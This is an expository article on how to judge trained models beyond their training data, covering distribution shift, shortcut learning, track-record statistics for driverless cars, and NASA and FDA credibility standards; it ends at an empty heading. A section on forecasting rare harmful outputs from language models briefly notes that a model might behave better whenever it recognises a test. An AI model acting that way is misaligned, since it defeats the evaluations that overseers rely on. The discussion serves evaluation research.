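# Judging a trained model outside its training data before it has a track record

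## What it means to trust a model beyond its training data

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, and weather services use them to forecast storms. People often want to use a model in conditions its examples did not cover, such as at a hospital that contributed no scans or in a summer hotter than any on record. The model has no track record there, that is, no set of observed outcomes from real use of the same model under known conditions. Anyone who must decide whether to trust the model before such outcomes exist needs another kind of evidence. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as generalisation, and statisticians and engineers faced versions of it long before them.

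### Fitting a model and scoring it

In supervised learning, the most common kind of training, each example pairs an input x (such as a chest X-ray) with the right answer y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly measures the discrepancy between the model's outputs and the right answers, using a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A model that does well on its training examples may have memorized them, so developers hold some examples out of training and test the finished model on those.

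*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of machine-learning tests, distinguishes a model's empirical error from its expected error. The empirical error is the model's average error on the held-out examples. The expected error is the average error it would make over an endless supply of cases from the same distribution, which specifies what cases turn up and how often. The empirical error is a fair estimate of the expected error if the held-out examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough.

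"Enough" has an exact meaning. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard bound for m held-out examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

For 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.014, so a model that errs on 1% of those examples has, with 95% confidence, an expected error below about 2.4%. With a million examples, the added term shrinks to 0.0014. The formula holds for any function, whatever the model's inner workings, but only on the distribution that supplied the held-out examples. Cases from the same process as the training data are in-distribution, and cases from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD). Extending the result to another distribution requires strong assumptions about how the two relate, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*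 points out, and the held-out score cannot supply them.

Developers often make the estimate of a model's performance less reliable even for familiar cases. If they score many models on one held-out set and keep the best, that model's score overstates its quality, sometimes substantially, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Testing the chosen model on fresh data of the same kind corrects this error but does not show how the model will perform under new conditions.

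### How conditions shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of inputs and answers, p(x, y), is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely each answer is for a given input. Either factor can change without the other. A change in p(x) alone is a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. A change in p(y|x) is a concept shift, in which the same input now calls for a different answer, for instance because new knowledge has moved the boundary of a category.

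There is also label shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. A disease that spreads without changing its symptoms is an example. Hodge and colleagues stretch the term to cover answers that were absent from the training data, which seems to merge two different problems. If a disease becomes three times as common, the old examples still show what it looks like, whereas a detector built for European traffic signs has no old examples of Chinese ones.

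Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. One example that Hodge and colleagues list under covariate shift is a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit. But if a model receives only the number, 30 used to indicate frost and now indicates a hot day, which is a change in p(y|x). Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that some shift is inevitable for systems used in the real world, because training can't cover every situation and the world keeps changing afterwards.

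### Two cues that agree

Suppose a developer wants to sort photographs into cows and camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Training could produce a shape model, which uses the animal's outline, or a background model, which uses the colour of the ground. Assume for simplicity that each model reads its cue perfectly and that a random 1% of the photographs are mislabelled. Both models then score 99% on held-out photographs from the same collection, and both are marked wrong on exactly the same photographs, the mislabelled ones.

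If a share q of the photographs instead show cows on beaches or camels in meadows, the shape model still scores 99%. The background model gets 99% of the ordinary photographs right but only 1% of those with swapped backgrounds, where a wrong label happens to match its wrong answer. Its accuracy is therefore 0.99 − 0.98q.

| Share of photographs with crossed cues | Shape model | Background model |
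| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (the held-out test) | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 99% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 99% | 1% |

Testing the models on more photographs of the original kind could not have given any warning, because the cues agree in all of those photographs and the two models give the same answer whenever the cues agree. A million more would only have measured both models' 99% scores more precisely.

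Real collections are seldom so strict. If one photograph in a thousand has crossed cues, a held-out set of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and the background model scores about 98.9%. Anyone who scored those ten separately would immediately see a failure that is too small to notice in the average.

This problem is called underspecification. Several models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Large experiments, described later with tests on shifted data, look for it in working systems. Sometimes the data don't even determine the right answer. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients, and then finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three.

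*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions varied, so it had learned position. The paper uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails on other data.

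The network relied on position because of its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learning system tends to adopt when several fit the data. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because its design makes it respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern lies in the picture. Inductive biases can be strong. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which networks consistently relied on one of two equally predictive features, or even on the less predictive one. In its own experiments, nonlinear models showed more shortcut bias than linear ones, and deeper models showed still more.

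A shortcut does no damage until conditions change so that it no longer works. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows this for a model with one stable feature and one unstable one. Correlations in the training data determine whether the fitted rule switches to relying on the unstable feature. Whether that rule then fails also depends on the correlation in the new data. If that correlation is negative, the rule makes more errors than guessing would. The table above has the same turning point, at q = 50%. Even a thorough examination of a model therefore cannot establish how it will perform without some knowledge of the conditions where it will be used.

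Testers can check whether a model relies on the wrong cue by changing which cue appears with which task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot-control models that follow instructions in words, keeps the familiar pairings of task and visual cue for its in-distribution test and swaps them for its out-of-distribution test. It also counts how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue instead of the one in the instruction, which distinguishes reliance on the wrong cue from a general inability to do the tasks. This method requires someone to suspect the cue beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital system had made a scan, for example from a metal token in the image, which its developers had not expected.

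### Validity, robustness and reliability

The shape model and the background model had the same score but did not deserve the same trust. The reason is hard to state partly because "trust" covers several claims: that a model is valid, robust or reliable. A valid model represents its domain correctly enough for the stated use and does not merely match past data. A robust model's output stays correct when inputs or conditions change in stated ways. A model's reliability is the probability that it performs correctly over a stated set of uses.

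Official usage is similar but not uniform. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, defines reliability as performance "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance across varied circumstances. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC classify robustness as part of reliability in their quality model for AI systems. It seems better to keep the terms separate, because a model can have one property without the other.

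The pneumonia detector could be reliable without being valid. It predicted reasonably well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans, but it did so by identifying the hospital and using the rate of pneumonia there, and it had learned little about pneumonia.

A model can be valid without being robust. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a car's braking distance grows as the square of its speed. If the model takes speeds in kilometres per hour but is connected to a speedometer that reports miles per hour, its predicted distances will be too short by a factor of about 2.6.

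A model can also be robust but unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) as accuracy under disturbance divided by accuracy in normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks in both conditions gets the maximum score, even though it fails at most of them.

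These properties also vary separately in measurements. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory evaluated more than 500 image classifiers on five measures, including accuracy on slightly different data and the ability to flag very different data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that funded the project, reports that almost every change to the training improved one measure and left the others roughly unchanged. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broad, loosely related task, which raised the robustness measures but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The result covers only three image tasks, so it is weak evidence for a general law, but it is a good reason not to infer one property from another.

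A claim of reliability covers a list of uses, and a claim of robustness covers a list of changes. A tester can work through either list. Only a claim of validity might extend to changes nobody thought to list, but it is also the hardest of the three to establish by scoring answers, as the cows and camels example shows.

### Between the examples and beyond them

An older way to mark the limits of trust is to distinguish interpolation, prediction between known cases, from extrapolation, prediction beyond them. With one input, the distinction is clear. The line y = x matches the curve y = sin x to better than 1% for x between 0 and 0.2, but at x = 2 the line gives 2 and the curve gives 0.91. Anyone who fitted the line to data from the narrow range would know that 0.1 lies inside it and 2 lies far outside. Engineers who build simulations use a similar notion, the domain of validation, which is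 the range of conditions over which someone has compared a model with reality and found it acceptable.

When a model has many inputs, "between the training examples" usually means inside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition is of little use for data such as images, because new points almost never fall inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. This result is exact only as d grows without limit, but at d = 100 the formula already gives about 11 trillion examples, and a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

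Pixels may be the wrong coordinates for this check, so Balestriero and colleagues repeated it on the internal features that a trained network computes from an image. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, 90% of test images fell inside the hull when they used ten randomly chosen features, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. They concluded that successful image models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that the hull is no guide to performance. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, all lie outside the hull but close to it.

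In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted the geometric result but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. He passed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image networks through a bottleneck and found that eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images did lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Even there, closeness to training examples correlated with accuracy more strongly than being inside the hull did.

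Both findings can be right because they concern different spaces, which makes the distinction hard to use as a guide to trust. Whether a photograph lies between the training examples depends on the coordinates, and the coordinates in which it looks familiar may come from the model being judged. The background model represents a cow on a beach as it would an ordinary camel, because it discards the only feature that sets the photograph apart from its training examples. Text doesn't even have an agreed starting set of coordinates, such as pixels. A new sentence can consist entirely of familiar words, and changing one word in a familiar sentence can reverse its meaning.

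### The hope placed in world models

Since distance from the training examples is hard to define, a more appealing reason to trust a model would be that it has learned how its domain works. A world model is a model's internal representation of a domain's states and the rules by which they change. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes systems that form a compact representation of their surroundings and predict how those surroundings may change, including in response to actions.

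In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a stricter and narrower test, which covers states but not the effects of actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. Its network contains a world model if some simple function of the network's internal activity gives the robot's state on a floor plan, and no equally simple function of the camera image does. The second condition excludes cases where the information was already easy to extract from the data without the network's processing.

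High accuracy does not show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board state in tic-tac-toe, yet few people would say that the table has a model of the game. The example also shows why a world model would be useful. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same board. If a sequence was missing from the examples used to build the table, the table has no entry for it. A system that tracks the board and applies the rules can still handle that sequence, because it may lead to a familiar position, and the same rules apply even if the position is new.

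A system can have an accurate world model and still fail outside its training data. If the rules of tic-tac-toe change so that three in a row loses, a system that tracks the board will still track it correctly, but it will keep aiming for three in a row. A network may also contain an accurate representation of its domain that has little influence on its outputs. Evidence of a world model therefore needs the same scrutiny as a held-out score, a mathematical guarantee or a long record of service elsewhere. Each should be judged by what it justifies believing about cases not yet seen.

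## What a track record proves, and how long one takes to build

A track record is the most direct evidence of reliability, and in the simplest case its strength takes one line of algebra. Suppose a model fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit on p, set this chance to 5%:

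(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, and after 30,000 it is about 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000. If a model got all 10,000 held-out examples right, the general bound for held-out examples would allow an error rate of up to 1.4%, whereas 3/n allows only 0.03%. The general bound is looser because it must also hold for error rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

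In the classical sense, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. If a thousand models all fail on 1% of cases, about 50 of them will get through 300 trials without a failure, and a buyer who chooses one of those 50 will still get a model that fails on 1% of cases.

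A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a model that fails once needs about 470 trials, instead of 300, to support the same 1% claim. A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than its length suggests. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that n clean trials will be followed by m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That is about one half when m equals n, and about 1% when m is a hundred times n.

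### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, according to remarks by Paddock that GlobalSpec reported.

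Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer if the improvement is modest. If the cars' fatality rate were 20% below the human one, it would take about 5 billion miles, according to the report. Human drivers would have about 54 fatalities over that distance and the cars about 43, a gap just large enough to rule out luck at the 95% level. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the test could require from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the outcome measured and the size of the improvement. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

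Measuring more frequent events takes far fewer miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crashes of all kinds. He argued that crashes might be the better measure, because seat belts and airbags would still keep most of them from killing anyone. This is reasonable as long as driverless cars have roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car with half as many crashes, but mostly at high speed, would do well on this measure and could still kill more people.

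### Failure rates too low to test

Some targets are far stricter than the human fatality rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the 3/n rule, such a claim needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one system about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel about 340 years.

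Butler and Finelli (1993) considered two ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and neither worked. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as engineers find and fix faults, but they also need too much testing when the target failure rate is this low. The other way is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that the system can keep working when one version fails. If their failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours. But separate teams can make the same mistake in the same difficult part of the program, and checking that the versions almost never fail together takes about as much testing as checking the combined system directly.

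Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it is often harder to demonstrate that a system meets an ultrahigh dependability requirement than to build one that does. A system may therefore be as safe as its designers hope even though no one can show it by testing. The argument doesn't depend on how the software was made, so it also applies to trained models.

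### A fleet with 271 million miles

Since 2016, Waymo has built a record of roughly the length that the RAND calculation required. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo had earlier reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, 275 million miles take about 16 months and 5 billion take 24 years. The cars could drive this far only because they were already carrying passengers, so the company had to decide that they were safe enough before it had this record.

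Waymo compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Its crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent than those of the human drivers. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A fleet that averaged 9 over the same distance would have 3 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

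Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than with human drivers. The human rate includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The record does not yet show whether the cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. The fleet has driven close to 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only if there have been no fatalities and the comparison is with the national average rate. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. The cars have also driven too few freeway miles to be judged there. They had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, compared with 13 expected from the human benchmark, but the difference is not statistically significant.

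Results for single cities can be weaker than they look. In three areas the cars had no serious-injury crashes at all, a reduction of 100%. The 3/n rule shows how much each of these clean records is worth:

| Area | Miles driven | Upper limit on serious-injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
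| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence by itself, and Austin's barely qualifies. Atlanta's is compatible with a higher crash rate than human drivers have. Anyone who believes the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta is relying mostly on the miles from other cities.

The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. The company compiles the comparison itself, but it uses federally required crash reports and publishes the data. Its method follows peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered the first 56.7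 million miles. For injuries on city streets in places like these, the record seems about as convincing as such records get.

### Starting with prior evidence

The calculation behind the 275 million miles leaves out anything the engineers knew before the first mile. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates these probabilities, called the prior, using the record. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can honestly give a probability for every possible rate.

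With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to specify only part of a prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars, the main input is a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal." Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least reassuring conclusion.

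For a clean record, this worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal ε and the other 10% just above p, the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Driving n clean miles multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about e^(n(p − ε)). Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. Improving the odds by that factor of 2.1 takes 69 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. Starting from even odds takes 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure.

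So the shorter record depends on being 90% confident, before any road test, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest two main grounds for such confidence. One is a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The other is how many similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults after long operation. Simulated driving without failures can add to this evidence, to the extent that the simulation is realistic. The prior therefore draws on the track records of older systems. A new kind of learned model without a verified backup has little such evidence behind it, and its developer's optimism is a poor substitute.

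The method partly guards against overconfidence. No amount of clean driving will support a claim that the car is safer than its engineering goal, and failures greatly increase the mileage needed. In the 5-billion-mile example with 43 fatalities, an assessor who started with 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles. Under the worst-case prior, fatalities are almost impossible for a car that met its goal, so each one is strong evidence that it didn't.

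The savings are most useful for modest targets. For a farm vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, with a goal of once in 10,000, the same 90% confidence reduces the requirement from about 3,000 miles without a failure to about 830.

### Near misses as evidence

A large language model may answer billions of queries a day after being tested on a thousand. A thousand harmless answers put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful ones, which still allows millions of harmful answers a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. A model would nearly always pass an ordinary test on a query it refuses 999 times in 1,000,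 but this method counts that query as a near miss.

Much of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and these get worse as the number of queries grows. The method converts each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries.

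In practice, if p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose p is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.05, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using machine-written queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide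 margin, but it may be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from one that needs fixing before release.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment used sampled answers, which are closer to what a developer wants to know. Its forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

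The method extrapolates from a thousand test queries to a hundred thousand real ones. It assumes that both come from the same distribution, so it does not cover new kinds of query. The assumption held in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from one pool. Jones and colleagues did not study any other case, and they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. The assumption would also fail if a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

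### How a record loses value

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, but real trials tend to come in clusters. Suppose a camera system passes 30,000 trials, 100 on each of 300 days, but its failures depend entirely on the day's weather. Those trials count as only 300 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses a related problem by giving a system one probability of failing in general and another of failing again right after a failure.

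Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been pointless, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it. Many logs also record only that the monitor failed, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

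Even a careful track record describes past conditions. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car with 69 million fatality-free miles in one city would need after moving to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the old miles count in full and it needs no more. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required. At 10% or below, the old miles guarantee nothing. The 80% figure exceeds the first city's because the first assessment began with strong evidence about the car's design, while the second begins with only the weaker belief that conditions are no worse.

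A track record can lose most of its value even when conditions improve. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where the share of hazardous scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is about how the two seasons compare, which winter driving alone cannot show.

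Updates raise the same difficulty, because a retrained model is in effect a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Few developers who update often can meet that condition. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because each release has too few on its own, and relies on a separate process to approve each new release. It uses the pooled record partly to check that process and partly as a reason to expect similar results in new places. This is sensible, but it leaves far fewer trials than the mileage suggests. The claim that the process works in new cities has had five trials so far.

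## Credibility standards for simulations, and where the analogy with learned models fails

A spacecraft may have to work on its first flight. Builders of commercial aircraft can check their simulations against many hours of test flights, but NASA (2026) explains in a handbook that its systems are often one of a kind and that it can seldom test them in flight. It therefore depends on computer models more than most industries do. Medical engineers face a similar problem when they use a simulation to judge a treatment that no patient has received. Both fields have written standards for a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its results for a stated use, based on documented evidence. Much of this practice was developed for simulations that apply the laws of physics. Engineers are now extending it to models that learn from data, and it fits some of them much better than others.

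### How a simulation earns trust

Researchers in Bologna built a simulation that uses a CT scan to estimate whether a person's hip would break in a fall. It calculates how much the impact would stretch or squeeze the thigh bone (the strain). *Extending Credibility Assessment of In Silico Medicine Predictors to Machine Learning Predictors* (Viceconti, Lanubile and colleagues, 2025) uses this simulation and a learned copy of it to show how engineers assess a model.

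The assessment has four parts. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with reality. In experiments on bones from cadavers, where the researchers could measure strain directly, the typical error was 7% of the largest strain. Uncertainty quantification works out how much imprecise inputs, such as an impact angle accurate only to within one degree, could change the result. Applicability analysis checks whether the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which doctors would use the model.

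Engineers require a simulation's total error to be small, and they also divide it among its sources to check that each part behaves as it should. The error from solving the equations approximately should be negligible, and the error from imprecise measurements should average out to zero. The rest comes from simplifications in the equations themselves. A score on held-out examples gives only the total error, so it can hide two large errors that cancel.

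In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for models that support the development of medical devices. Under this standard, the rigour of the assessment should match the risk of using the model. A developer first states the context of use, meaning the question the model helps to answer and the role its output plays in the decision. The risk then depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

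The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same reasoning. One of its hypothetical examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company testing it wants a model to decide which participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The risk is high because the model alone would make the decision and a mistake could be fatal. In the other example, a model checks pictures of vials to see whether each holds the right amount of an injectable drug. A mistake would also be serious, but the factory separately measures a sample from every batch, so it relies less on the model. This lowers the risk to medium, and the manufacturer therefore needs less evidence about its model.

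### NASA's scores and warning labels

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has 43 requirements and applies to every kind of model the agency uses. Several of its terms describe where engineers may use a model. The standard defines the domain of validation by the model's inputs, and engineers may compare the results with a referent, which can be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed model. The domain of verification is the region in which the program solves its equations accurately enough. The model's limits are wider than both domains, and the model doesn't work properly beyond them. Developers use the two domains, the limits and the model's assumptions to specify its permissible uses, which are the purposes for which NASA formally allows it.

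Requirement 26 allows engineers to go outside a simulation's permissible uses or its domains of verification and validation if they attach a warning, which NASA calls a placard, so that people who use the results know. The placard must state what kind of limit the engineers exceeded and by how much, and must assess the consequences for the results.

Engineers also score each model from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern its development: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and the management of the work. The other six concern a particular use of the model, and include how well the model fits that use, how uncertain the results are and how sensitive they are to changes in the inputs. To score a 2 for validation, the model must agree well with a similar system on at least some of the important outputs. A 3 requires agreement with the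 real system in a representative environment. A 4 requires agreement on every output, in the system's real operating environment and across the full range in which it will operate. A more detailed model can replace measurements of the real system only if it meets the same conditions, so a spacecraft's simulations can hardly score a 4 before its first flight.

NASA sets no pass mark. Each project chooses its own minimum score for each factor and reports any shortfall to the people making the decision. NASA also advises against combining the scores, because the factors are largely separate. An excellent technical review, for instance, can't make up for missing validation.

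The same caution applies to multiplying several confidence scores for a language model into one. Suppose five checks on a model each give 90% confidence that some aspect of it is sound. Multiplying them gives 59% confidence that all five aspects are sound, but only if the checks fail independently. They may not fail independently, because test questions that leaked into the training data could spoil several checks at once. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that the combined confidence is between 50% and 90%.

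The first edition of NASA's standard, in 2008, scored a model's "use history" as a separate factor. In the 2024 edition, NASA only recommends that engineers record this history. Past use still affects the score for how well a new use fits the model. A new use earns a 4 only if it lies within the domain of validation and is nearly identical to earlier uses. A model's first use gets at most a 1, even in the middle of the domain of validation. A new model can therefore score well on the other ten factors, but not on this one until someone has used it.

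### Applying the standards to learned models

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a faster model fitted to the simulation's inputs and outputs. If a surrogate built by machine learning supports a critical decision, NASA wants it to go through the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model. NASA also warns in its handbook that a surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it copies, and adds some of its own.

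NASA considers the choice and preparation of data perhaps the most important evidence about an AI model. The handbook suggests that developers show, where applicable, that they have:

- enough training data to fit every parameter to the level of confidence the application needs
- data that cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- looked for coincidental patterns in the data
- checked that the data are not so clean that the model cannot handle noisy inputs.

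A developer who had looked for coincidental patterns might have noticed that every cow in the photographs described earlier stood on grass. Coverage of abnormal conditions is harder to establish, because someone has to decide which ones to include.

According to NASA's handbook, the standard should suit most cases in which an AI model predicts how a real system will respond. It "may have less applicability" in other cases, such as chatbots and image generators that people use to support modelling work. For these, NASA recommends evaluation criteria from the field of AI instead.

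The FDA draft has seven steps, in which the developer defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The FDA drew the ideas behind the first three steps from V&V 40, while noting that ASME had developed that standard specifically for physics-based models. Those three steps determine how much evidence a model needs, and they work equally well for any kind of model. The fourth step deals with the kind of evidence needed, including how representative and traceable the training data are. ASME also has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, that works on machine learning standards.

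Viceconti and colleagues tried the engineering procedure on a learned surrogate of the hip simulation. They built the surrogate with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. Its typical error was 194 microstrain (millionths of the original length), and its largest was 1,282, just below the permitted maximum of 1,300. They also tested whether it gave an answer for every possible input and whether changing an input by 1% changed the answer only slightly.

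The surrogate passed only narrowly, and a bigger test could easily have found an error above 1,300, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of cases. The error also rose with strain, with a correlation of 0.57, which suggests a bias in the highly strained bones that matter most. Viceconti and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, which treats bone as perfectly elastic. That seems unlikely, because they measured the surrogate's error against the simulation and not against real bone. The surrogate may instead have pulled extreme values towards the average, as fitted models often do. Because the comparison was with the simulation, the 194 microstrain also excludes the simulation's own error of 7%.

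### Variables that are silent in training

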